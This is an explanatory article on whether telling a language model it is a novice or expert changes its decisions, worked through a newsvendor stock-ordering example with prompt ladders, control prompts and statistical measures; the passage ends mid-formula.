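# Does telling a language model to act as a novice or an expert change its decisions?

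## What a skill label is and what it might change

A skill label is a phrase in a prompt, the text given to a language model, that states a level of skill, such as "you are a novice investor" or "you are an expert physician". A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text by predicting what comes next. Many people add skill labels hoping for better answers, and The Markup (2024), a US news outlet, described giving the model a role as common advice in prompt-writing guides. Others want the model to stand in for a person, such as a beginner for a trainee teacher to practise on. In both cases, it matters whether the label changes the model's decision or only how the decision is worded.

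Ordering stock is a convenient example because the best order can be calculated. In the newsvendor problem, a seller has to fix an order before knowing how many customers will come. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave language models a version of this problem. Each unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12, leftovers are worth nothing, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The goal is to make as much profit as possible over 15 rounds. A sold unit earns 9 francs and an unsold one loses 3, so one more unit is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is at least one in four. The best order is therefore about 225 units, which gives an expected profit of about 1,017 francs a round. Ordering 150 units, roughly the average demand, gives about 903.

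Suppose a tester puts one sentence before this problem: "You are a novice shopkeeper." A second prompt replaces "novice" with "intermediate", a third uses "expert", and nothing else changes. This set of prompts is a skill ladder, and the problem without the added sentence is the no-persona baseline. Real beginners would probably order too little. *AIM-Bench* (2025) describes how people start from a number at hand, such as average demand, and adjust too little towards the best order. A convincing novice would therefore order between 150 and 225, and the expert would order 225. But the model might order 225 all three times and change only its explanation. There is some reason to expect this, because in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models given the newsvendor problem without special instructions already ordered close to the best quantity, and their orders varied much less than those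 of human subjects. In that case, an expert label could improve the order only slightly, so any large change would have to come from the novice end of the ladder.

### Why a label might work, and why a novice label might not

A persona is a character or role that a prompt assigns to a model, and a skill label is one kind of persona content. Personas often appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, give the example of ChatGPT, whose default system prompt included the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities,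 a process called sampling. A model may therefore order 225 units on one run and 200 on the next, even when the prompt contains no skill label.

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, a model learns to predict how documents continue, using an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum discussions by people of every skill level. A beginner's question on a chess forum continues differently from a grandmaster's commentary, and a model that cannot tell them apart will predict both badly. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) makes this argument with an imaginary encyclopedia. Each article has one author, who belongs to one of three groups with different beliefs. To predict the rest of an article, a model has to work out from the opening which kind of author probably wrote it. Once it can do that, a suitable opening is enough to make it imitate that kind of author.

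There is direct evidence that a language model can learn to estimate skill, at least in a small and artificial setting. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studies a model trained only to predict the next character in records of chess games, without being told how good the players were. The paper uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to sort players into those rated below 1550 and those rated above 2050. The probe did significantly better on the trained model than on a copy with random weights, which suggests that the model had learned to estimate skill because skill helps to predict the next move. It is still only a hypothesis that this estimate influences which move the model picks.

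Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let c be the text so far, u the next utterance, and z the state of the person speaking, including beliefs, goals and mood. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The probability of an utterance is the average of the probabilities that each possible speaker would say it, weighted by how likely that speaker is given the text so far, c. A skill label is part of c, so it should raise the weight of speakers with the stated skill and lower the weight of the rest. The model's decisions should shift accordingly.

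The second stage, post-training, has the opposite effect. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how it works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The developers present the model with dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model so that helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies become more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. An expert label fits this training well, but a novice label calls for mistakes, which the training has made less likely. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where a model playing a novice shows knowledge or reasoning the novice should lack. Pretraining may also contribute to this problem. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) points out that much of the text on solving problems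 consists of polished expert solutions that leave out the hesitation and wrong turns.

Researchers disagree about how much a prompt can still do after post-training. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training largely stops the preceding text from shaping the speaker's personality, so the model answers in one voice whatever the context. They compared seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families before and after post-training. Before it, human dialogue was about as predictable to the models as their own output. Afterwards, their own output was highly predictable to them and human dialogue was markedly less so. This is good evidence that post-training narrows the range of voices, but the experiment did not involve skill labels, and the largest model had only 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets).

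Marks and colleagues think that more survives post-training. In their account, the model keeps all the characters it learned in pretraining, and post-training mainly determines which one appears by default. They cite experiments in which system prompts strengthened or weakened internal patterns for traits such as sycophancy, and others in which the Assistant's internal representation was close to those of helpful, professional human characters. If they are right, an expert is close to the default character and a novice is far from it. They are unsure how complete their account is. Still, both views suggest that expert labels would change the model's decisions only slightly and that the model would play a novice unreliably.

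### Style, correctness and open choices

A skill label might change a model's answer in several ways, which experiments on personas have not always distinguished. It may change the answer's style, meaning its length, tone, vocabulary and how confident it sounds. It may change whether the answer is correct, when the question has a known right answer. Or it may change a choice on which competent people differ, such as how much risk to take with one's savings.

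The stock order can show any of these. If an "expert" reply discusses underage costs and critical ratios, a "novice" reply worries about waste, and both order 225, they differ only in style. If the novice orders 150 when the prompt asks for the greatest possible profit, the label has made the answer worse. But if the prompt doesn't ask for maximum profit, 150 is not clearly a mistake. An order of 225 loses money in about 19% of rounds and an order of 150 in about 12%, so a shopkeeper who could not afford a bad week might sensibly prefer the smaller one. You can't tell from the order alone whether a novice label produced poor arithmetic or greater caution. Other prompts can also change a model's appetite for risk fairly easily. The models in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* changed their orders when the prompt stated an attitude to risk, but those prompts didn't mention skill, so whether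 the word "novice" also implies an attitude to risk would need a separate test.

### Drawing out the best work or simulating a person

People use skill labels for two purposes, and the same result can be a success for one and a failure for the other. Someone who writes "you are an expert in inventory management" usually wants the best order the model can produce. For that purpose, the right comparison is with the no-persona baseline, and a label that changes nothing does no harm. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, question whether expert labels should improve answers at all, since a good model ought to be competent without a reminder. They do ask that an expert label not make answers worse.

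Simulations are judged by how closely they resemble people, not by whether their answers are right. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska work with simulated pupils on whom teachers practise, and each pupil should keep its assigned misconceptions throughout the conversation. A pupil who suddenly subtracts correctly spoils the exercise. Other researchers use models in place of survey respondents or product users. They also need the models to resemble real people, so an order of 225 from every novice would be a bad result. The right result is not obvious because, as Kang and colleagues stress, a few traits leave an individual almost entirely unspecified. "Novice shopkeeper" fits many people who would order very different amounts, and a faithful simulation would have to reproduce that spread as well as the average order.

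### The first experiments, 2023 to 2024

Research on personas and performance grew quickly in the months after ChatGPT's release, using models that developers have long since replaced. Three early experiments shaped the debate, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

A May 2023 paper studied in-context impersonation, which means telling a model in the prompt to be someone else. A model told to be a bird expert described birds better than the same model told to be a car expert. A model told to be a man described cars better than one told to be a woman, and the authors interpreted this as a sign of bias. Luz de Araujo and colleagues list the paper among studies that lacked a no-persona control. Without that control, we can't tell whether the bird-expert label may have improved the descriptions of birds or the car-expert label may have made them worse.

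*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, used much more elaborate labels. The researchers had GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, describe an ideal expert for each task. For a question about the structure of the atom, it wrote a long paragraph about a physicist with a deep understanding of subatomic particles. GPT-3.5 then answered with this description in its prompt. The researchers did this for 52,000 instructions and deleted openings such as "As a physicist" from the answers. They then had a stronger model, GPT-4, compare the expert answers with ordinary ones on a random sample of 500 instructions. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary answer in 23%.

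This win reflects a judge's preference, and nobody checked whether more of the answers were correct. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, so a judge that favors long answers would have given much the same verdict. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness. They also tried a short fixed instruction to imagine being an expert in the field, which is much closer to a plain skill label, and the answers averaged 109 words. When *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested the method on reasoning problems with known answers, accuracy rose by an average of 1%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = .21).

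Zheng and colleagues measured correctness from the start. They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, both with no role as a control and with each of 162 roles. Of these roles, 112 were occupations and most of the others were relationships such as "mother" or "boss". The first version of the paper, from November 2023, tested three small open models (FLAN-T5-XXL, Llama-2-7b-chat and OPT-iml-max-1.3B) on 2,457 questions. It reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over the question alone, but that matching the role to the subject made no significant difference. Jiaxin Pei, a member of the team, told The Markup that they had expected engineers, for example, to do better on engineering questions.

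The final version, of October 2024, reversed the main result. The team tested nine models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families on 2,410 questions. Most personas made no significant difference compared with the control, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the question's own field did better than other roles by a statistically reliable but tiny margin, about 0.4 of a percentage point. The models, prompt templates and questions had changed between the versions, so it is hard to say what produced the earlier gain. Picking the best of the 162 roles separately for each question would have raised accuracy considerably. This is weaker evidence for personas than it sounds, because with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, one will often be right by luck, and the methods the team tried for choosing a role in advance did little better than a random pick.

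Much of the apparent conflict arises because these experiments made different comparisons and measured different outcomes. A model told to be a bird expert can outperform one told to be a car expert, and a judge can prefer an expert persona's longer answers, even when the share of correct answers is no higher than without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models, often without stating which one, and some papers gave the persona condition an unfair advantage, such as a stronger model to process its answers. In their own tests, which included baselines and nine open-weight models, expert labels usually helped or made no significant difference, but they lowered performance on a minority of tasks. The early work also provided little evidence about novices. ExpertPrompting used only experts, and Zheng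 and colleagues tested occupations and relationships, with no graded levels of skill in a single trade.

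## Writing the skill levels and the control prompts

### Whose skill the prompt states

"You are a novice shopkeeper" describes the model's own role, and a model that plays the role faithfully should order as a beginner would. "You order stock for a novice shopkeeper" describes the person the model acts for. That shopkeeper's inexperience doesn't change the prices or the demand, so 225 units is still the most profitable order. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses the second kind of prompt. It tells the model that it is an assistant to a user who relies on it for every decision. It then describes the user and offers two options. A baseline version leaves out the description.

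The label can also describe the user. "I'm a novice shopkeeper. How many should I order?" should get the same number as an expert's question, perhaps with a simpler explanation. A writer can easily change the request by accident when adding this kind of label. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which studies how models respond to factual errors, the novice is studying for an exam in the subject and asks for search terms and study resources, while the expert is a professor of the subject and asks for academic papers. The different requests make both queries realistic, but a difference between the replies could come from the request rather than the stated skill.

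In a game, the label may describe the opponent, and changing a decision in response can be good judgement. A good player might try a trap against a beginner that would fail against a master. The stock order has no opponent, so if the prompt fixes the demand, the order should stay at 225 even when the prompt mentions a novice competitor across the street.

The label should name a field, whoever it describes. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, point out that a doctoral student in computer science may be a novice in quantum mechanics. Even "expert shopkeeper" is a little vague, since a shopkeeper can be excellent at serving customers and poor at ordering stock.

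### Labels, descriptions and ladders in use

A bare label is short, and a tester can easily keep the rest of the prompt identical. But the model has to infer what a novice is like, and in some tests a one-sentence novice prompt changed nothing. A description of abilities gives the model more detail, but it also adds many words that differ between levels, any of which might cause a change. A number, such as a chess rating, allows fine steps, but only in fields that have a rating scale, which shopkeeping does not.

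A worked example shows the model a decision that someone at the stated level has made. An example such as "Last week you ordered 150 units" is vivid, but the model may copy the 150. Stating a strategy directs the decision even more. If the novice prompt instructs the model to order about the average demand, an order near the average shows only that the model follows instructions. Even if real novices order that way, the prompt is strategy framing, which means it states a goal, rule or way of playing instead of a level of skill.

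Luz de Araujo and colleagues built three ladders of prompts, and each changes something besides skill. The education ladder has six levels: uneducated, primary school, middle school, high school, college and graduate. The lowest prompt says "You are uneducated", while the others begin "You are a person with", so the lowest level differs in phrasing as well as education. Education is also only loosely related to skill at a particular task, since a philosophy graduate, for example, may never have ordered stock.

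The specialisation ladder has three levels, broad, focused and niche, and the model is described as an expert at all of them. The researchers showed another model, Gemma-2-27B-it, some examples and had it write the labels for each question. For a question about elephants, the example labels are expert in biology, in zoology and in elephants. A narrow label can give the model a hint. One example problem asks for the remainder when a sum is divided by 7, and its niche label is "modular arithmetic", the relevant branch of mathematics. In another task, the model has to follow a passage that may conflict with what it already knows. The niche label there describes an expert who is good at applying information from text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which tells the model how to do the task. If the model then did better, the improvement might be due entirely to the hint and not to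 the stated expertise.

The third ladder varies how well the expert's field matches the question. For a geometry problem, the model might be told to act as an expert in geometry, algebra or law. This helps check whether the named field matters, but all three are experts, and the prompt doesn't specify how good any of them is at geometry. So none of the three ladders runs from novice to expert within one field.

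### The Dreyfus stages

Testers can base fuller descriptions on a theory of how people learn, which Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus set out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980). In their model, learners begin with explicit rules and gradually come to respond to whole situations. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, explains that instruction normally begins by breaking the task into "context-free features" that a beginner can recognise without experience, such as a speedometer reading or the cooking time in a recipe.

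The names of the stages have changed. Teaching slides from the University of Michigan give the 1980 list as novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Cao and Huang use the later list, which adds advanced beginner after novice and ends with expert. A prompt should therefore describe the stage as well as name it. The table summarises the later list, with sentences a shopkeeper prompt might use.

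| Stage | How the person works | What a prompt could say |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows fixed rules step by step and feels little responsibility for the result | "You follow the ordering rule you learned, whatever the circumstances." |
| Advanced beginner | Notices some circumstances but can't tell which matter, and is easily overwhelmed | "You notice many details and give them all the same weight." |
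| Competent | Chooses a goal and a plan, ignores what doesn't serve them, and feels responsible | "You decide what you want to achieve and plan the order around it." |
| Proficient | Sees from experience what matters, then reasons about what to do | "You see at once which costs matter, then work out the order." |
| Expert | Sees what matters and responds without deliberating | "You know what to order without working it out." |

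Cao and Huang turned the five stages into paragraph-long prompts for simulated users, played by GPT-4o Mini. Each paragraph describes what the person knows, what kind of information they rely on, how they sort it, how they decide and how much they care about the outcome. To specify what each user knew, the researchers had GPT-5 list the concepts needed to understand the answer to a question, along with the lowest stage at which a person would understand each one. A simulated novice was supposed to know only the novice concepts, and a simulated expert all of them. For the stock order, the novice could be given the prices but not the one-in-four rule for finding the best order.

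Telling the model that the shopkeeper doesn't know the rule is a more direct attempt to prevent competence leakage than the word "novice" alone. It also limits what a tester can usefully ask, because the answer to "Do you know the rule?" is already in the prompt. Better evidence is the size of the order, which the prompt doesn't specify.

The Dreyfus descriptions also have a drawback for tasks that need calculation. In Cao and Huang's prompts, the novice reasons slowly, step by step, and the expert no longer does. Language models often do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps. A model given the expert prompt might therefore guess at the order while one given the novice prompt calculated 225, and the novice prompt would produce better decisions for a reason unrelated to knowledge of the trade. The psychologist Fernand Gobet and a colleague have also disputed the theory, arguing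 that there is no evidence for distinct stages and that experts often reason slowly, as chess players do when they calculate ahead. Stuart Dreyfus replied that chess is a poor guide to skill in general. A tester can avoid this dispute by keeping the descriptions of knowledge and attention and leaving out any instruction about how long to think.

### What each control rules out

Suppose the expert prompt produces an order of 225 and the novice prompt produces an order of 180. If a baseline prompt with no persona also produces 225, the expert label had no effect and the novice label lowered the order.

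An irrelevant persona tests whether any persona would have lowered the order. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used twelve names and six favourite colours, and in the worst cases these cut performance by almost 30 percentage points. If "Your favourite colour is green" also lowers the order to 180, the result is no evidence that the word "novice" caused the drop. A colour is probably a safer choice than a name, which can suggest a gender or a culture.

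A tester can also keep the persona and change the question. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives a model a high or low preference for risk, then asks it to choose between two sales regions with the same expected volume and between phone cases that differ only in colour. The persona should affect only the first choice. The tester needs both, because a model that ignored the persona completely would pass the colour test. In the shop, the tester could ask for both a stock order and a colour for the door.

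A persona also makes the prompt longer, so another control replaces it with neutral text of the same length. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested models that return a probability for each option on a list. Adding a persona lowered the accuracy of one of them, Jev 1.13, by 0.3 points compared with adding nothing. Persona and politeness lines together scored 1.08 points higher than a neutral prefix of equal length (90% interval −0.02 to +2.22). Both differences are small enough to be chance, but they point in opposite directions, so it is worth running both comparisons.

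Neutral text can also have an effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about the life of the person it would play, and measured the effect in the model's internal activity. The biographical facts scored +0.88. Neutral facts of similar length, such as a description of Antarctica, scored +0.33. Without that control, the whole +0.88 would have looked like an effect of the persona.

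Another option is to replace the persona's details with those of a different persona. *PsyAgent* (2026) did this and matched the length almost exactly, at an average of 513.92 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) against 514.27. The paper warns that the borrowed details may contradict the rest of the prompt, which would worsen the control's results and make the real persona look better by comparison. For a one-line skill label, a bland sentence is safer. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) made its neutral prompts slightly longer than the prompts under test, so extra length could not explain any advantage of the tested prompts.

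Personas tend to make answers longer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues that the persona itself causes the extra length, so length is a mediator, a step through which the persona has its effect. Comparing only answers of similar length can therefore remove part of the effect that the tester wants to measure. The paper reports results with and without adjusting for length. For the stock order, a longer answer might contain a calculation that leads to 225, and the label would still have changed the decision.

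Finally, an effect may depend on a particular word, such as "novice" rather than "beginner", so every level needs several paraphrases, with the same changes of wording at each level. If decisions differ as much between two paraphrases of "novice" as between novice and expert, the ladder hasn't shown an effect of skill. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) ran a similar check on risky choices with eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It opened the prompt with "You will be provided with", "Here are" or "Please consider", and the difference between reasoning and conversational models persisted. However, someone who tries enough paraphrases will find one that seems to work. When Bodner screened 53 edits that added no relevant content, without requiring a minimum effect size, 12 passed. The tester should therefore choose the paraphrases before seeing any results and report them all.

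### When the layout changes

The same persona can have different effects depending on how its text is formatted. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

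The persona was a strategic player who tries to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and adapts. The researchers wrote it as two plain sentences, as a "descriptive" list of four bullet points and as a table. For each version, two copies of the same model received that version and played each other 30 times. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the plain sentences and 23.0% with the bullet points, a fall of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3).

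| Model | Change in cooperation, plain to descriptive (points) | Change in cooperation, plain to tabular (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

No layout was safe for every model, or even for one model in every setting. Switching from plain text to the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 58.9 points when it played against four simple fixed strategies, although the table seems harmless for that model elsewhere. Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game and the record of earlier rounds. These changes mattered much less than the persona's layout for every model except DeepSeek V3.2, which showed small effects throughout.

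Layout may not explain the whole effect, because the wording also changed slightly. The plain version begins "You are a strategic participant" and mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence. The bulleted version drops that opening and turns the ending into a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive", which might well encourage defection. The persona also describes a strategy rather than a level of skill, so the size of the effect may not carry over to skill labels. Still, a researcher could easily treat the two versions as interchangeable. A ladder with a one-sentence novice and a bulleted expert profile would be impossible to interpret. Every level should have the same layout, and it is worth repeating the whole ladder in a second layout.

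### A set of prompts for the stock order

The prompts below differ only in their opening sentence. They all continue: "Each unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12. Unsold units are worth nothing. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. Make as much profit as you can. How many units do you order?"

| Prompt | Opening sentence | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | None | The model orders this amount anyway |
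| Role without skill | "You are a shopkeeper." | The role matters and the level doesn't |
| Novice | "You are a novice shopkeeper." | Stated skill changes the order |
| Intermediate | "You are an intermediate shopkeeper." | Stated skill changes the order |
| Expert | "You are an expert shopkeeper." | Stated skill changes the order |
| Irrelevant persona | "You are a left-handed shopkeeper." | Any personal detail changes the order |
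| Neutral text | "Here is a short question." | Any extra sentence changes the order |
| Paraphrase, at all three levels | "Your skill as a shopkeeper is at novice level." | One particular wording causes the change |

The second prompt is needed because "novice shopkeeper" specifies both a job and a skill level, and the no-persona baseline removes both. The request for an answer must also be the same in every prompt. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* has separate versions that ask for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a short mathematical explanation. If only the expert had to show some mathematics, that request might have improved the order.

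Suppose the tester writes the expert prompt as "You are an expert shopkeeper. Be careful," because experts are careful people. The prompt now differs from the novice one in both the label and the instruction. If the novice orders 180 and this expert orders 210, the label may have made the model more skilful, or the instruction may have made it check its arithmetic, which the same instruction would have done for a novice too. The instruction could also hide the label's effect. If the model takes "careful" to mean avoiding unsold stock, an expert who would have ordered 225 might order 180, the same as the novice, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the label has no effect.

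The simplest repair is to delete "Be careful." If the instruction is of interest, the tester can add it to both levels and run four prompts. Here is one possible set of results, with invented numbers:

| | Without "Be careful" | With "Be careful" |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 180 | 210 |
| Expert | 180 | 210 |

The faulty comparison, between the novice without the instruction and the expert with it, gives a difference of 30 units. The instruction accounts for all 30 units, because the novice and the expert have the same value within each column.

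Other additions are harder to notice. "A novice shopkeeper who is worried about losing money" includes an attitude to risk, and "an expert shopkeeper who maximises profit" repeats the goal for one level only. A quick way to find such additions is to put the prompts side by side and cross out every word they share. Only the words that set the skill level should be left.

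## Measuring whether decisions changed

Once the prompts are fixed, the tester has to choose what to record. A skill label may change one outcome and leave another alone.

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the model decides correctly, suits questions with a known answer. For the stock order, the tester could count any order within 10 units of 225 as correct, or record the expected profit, which also shows how costly a mistake is. Measured accuracy also depends on the software that extracts the decision from the reply. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, kept one model's replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If an expert label makes replies longer, a crude filter may extract the price of a unit instead of the order, which would lower measured accuracy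 even though the decisions are the same.

Where competent people differ, it makes more sense to record how often the model chooses each option, because an average isn't enough. A model that orders 150 units half the time and 300 the other half averages 225, but it earns about 905 francs a round, compared with 1,017 for a model that always orders 225.

A risk score combines several choices into one number. For example, researchers can offer the model ten choices between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average payoff, then count the gambles it takes. Consistency is the share of cases in which two runs of the same prompt give the same decision. Telling a model to act as a novice could make its decisions less consistent without changing their average, which might be useful for simulating beginners.

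Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *Maya a1* (2026) defines by sorting the answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A model that is 90% confident on every question and right on 80% has a calibration error of 10 points. If a novice label lowers its confidence to 60% without changing any answers, the error rises to 20 points and the model goes from overconfident to underconfident. Small tests tend to give too high an error because accuracy within each bin varies by chance.

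### Questions that repeat the label

A restating question asks the model for information already given in its skill label. For example, the model playing the shopkeeper might answer a ten-question survey, with each answer scored from 1 to 5 and the total used as a risk score. Seven questions ask for decisions, such as whether to stock an untested product. The other three ask how much experience the shopkeeper has, how well they understand demand and how skilled they are at ordering. The novice scores 1 on each of those three and the expert scores 5. If both score 3 on all seven decisions, the novice's total is 24 and the expert's is 36. The whole difference comes from the model repeating its prompt, even though it makes the expert seem much more willing to take risks.

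Questionnaires that sort investors by risk tolerance often mix questions that ask for a decision with questions that restate the label. The tester should total the decision questions separately and use the others only to check that the model has picked up the label. Some questions fall in between. "How confident are you about this order?" doesn't repeat the word "novice", but a model could easily answer it from the label alone.

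### Expertise advantage, robustness and fidelity

Luz de Araujo and colleagues define three measures for tasks with right answers. Let M(p, T) be the model's performance on task T with persona p, and let ∅ stand for no persona.

Expertise advantage = M(expert, T) − M(∅, T)

Robustness = the minimum, over all irrelevant personas p, of M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Fidelity = τ(expected order, observed order)

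If a model scores 80% without a persona and 81% as an expert, its expertise advantage is 1 point. If it scores 80%, 79% and 74% with three irrelevant personas, its robustness is −6 points, the difference between the worst of those scores and its score without a persona. Ideally, expertise advantage is zero or more, robustness is zero and fidelity is 1.

The τ in the last formula is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. For every pair of skill levels, the tester checks whether the higher level performed better. Tau is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the number of pairs. A ladder with three levels has three pairs and six possible results, leaving ties aside:

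| Observed order, worst to best | Pairs as expected | Pairs reversed | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, intermediate, expert | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Novice, expert, intermediate | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Intermediate, novice, expert | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Intermediate, expert, novice | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| Expert, novice, intermediate | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| Expert, intermediate, novice | 0 | 3 | −1 |

If the labels have no effect and the order is random, all six orders are equally likely. About one test in six will then show a perfect order, so a tau of 1 on a single task is weak evidence. With ten independent tasks, one or two perfect orders would be unremarkable, but five or more would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Using more levels also makes a perfect order less likely by chance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used six education levels, which can fall into 720 orders, only one of them perfect.

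Tau also doesn't measure how large the differences between scores are. Scores of 80.0%, 80.1% and 80.2% give the same tau as 40%, 60% and 80%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore resampled the model's responses 10,000 times and reported tau only when its 95% interval excluded zero. This removes many accidental orderings, but a tiny difference can still pass if the test is large enough, so it is best to report the scores next to tau.

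### When accuracy stays almost the same

All three measures start from average performance, which can stay almost constant while many individual decisions change. Here is an invented test of 500 cases, each run once without a persona and once with a novice label:

| | Right with novice label | Wrong with novice label |
|---|---|---|
| Right without persona | 340 | 60 |
| Wrong without persona | 50 | 50 |

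Accuracy falls from 80% (400 of 500 cases) to 78% (390 cases), but 110 cases, or 22%, change between right and wrong. Of these, 60 go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, so they nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure.

A flip is a case on which the decision differs between two prompts or two runs. The invented test therefore has at least 110 flips, plus any among the 50 cases that stayed wrong but changed from one wrong answer to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition that counts only changes between right and wrong. It studies compression, which reduces the memory or computation a model needs by storing its numbers less precisely or removing parts of it. In tests on Llama 2 and Yi models, now long superseded, storing the numbers less precisely usually changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but up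 to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong.

A random disturbance can repair about as many answers as it spoils, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because wrong answers change more easily. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to be ones that scored only slightly above the alternatives. In one compressed version of the largest Llama 2 model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. A skill label could plausibly disturb close decisions in the same way.

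Singh found the same pattern in published results for compressed models. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the original and compressed models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the decisions are the same. These studies changed the model, not the prompt, so they don't show how many decisions a skill label changes.

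### Flips between identical runs

Sampling alone changes some decisions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two samples from the same unchanged model before looking for a real difference. It also cites tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 in which a model's repeated answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. In Bodner's tests, Jev 1.13 kept the same top option on 96.8% to 100% of identical requests.

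The rate depends on the task as well as the model, so the tester has to measure it on the same cases. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a case correctly without a persona and probability q with a novice label. The chance that one run of each prompt will differ in correctness is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Let p be the chance of a right answer on a case without the persona, and q the chance with it. Two runs without the persona differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with it differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rates from the rate at which a run with the persona differs from a run without it leaves (p − q)². This is zero if the persona has no effect on the case and positive if it raises or lowers the chance of a right answer.

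Suppose that in the invented test, two runs of the same prompt differ in correctness on 18% of cases, whichever prompt is used. Most of the 22% is then ordinary variation, and the label accounts for the other 4 points. That excess still corresponds to a typical shift of about 20 percentage points in the chance of answering a case correctly, up on some cases and down on others. But with only 500 cases, the excess is uncertain. The tester can put an interval around it with a bootstrap, which involves drawing many new sets of 500 from the same cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the excess each time.

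Skipping the repeat runs can lead to the wrong conclusion. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared how often models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were reordered and when the same question was repeated. Reordering clearly caused more changes than repetition for only one model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's sampling is, and at zero the model gives its most likely answer almost every time. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran their tests this way, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. On a yes-or-no question at temperature zero, a label that lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49% flips the decision, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% leaves the decision unchanged. Some answers may also still flip between runs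 for reasons unrelated to the label. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) checks for this by rerunning an unchanged model with its questions in different orders and group sizes.

### The paired test

The next step is to find out whether the fall from 80% to 78% could be luck. Both prompts faced the same 500 cases, so the right test is a paired one, usually McNemar's. It uses only the cases that changed between right and wrong. If the label neither helps nor harms accuracy overall, each of these cases is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

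χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

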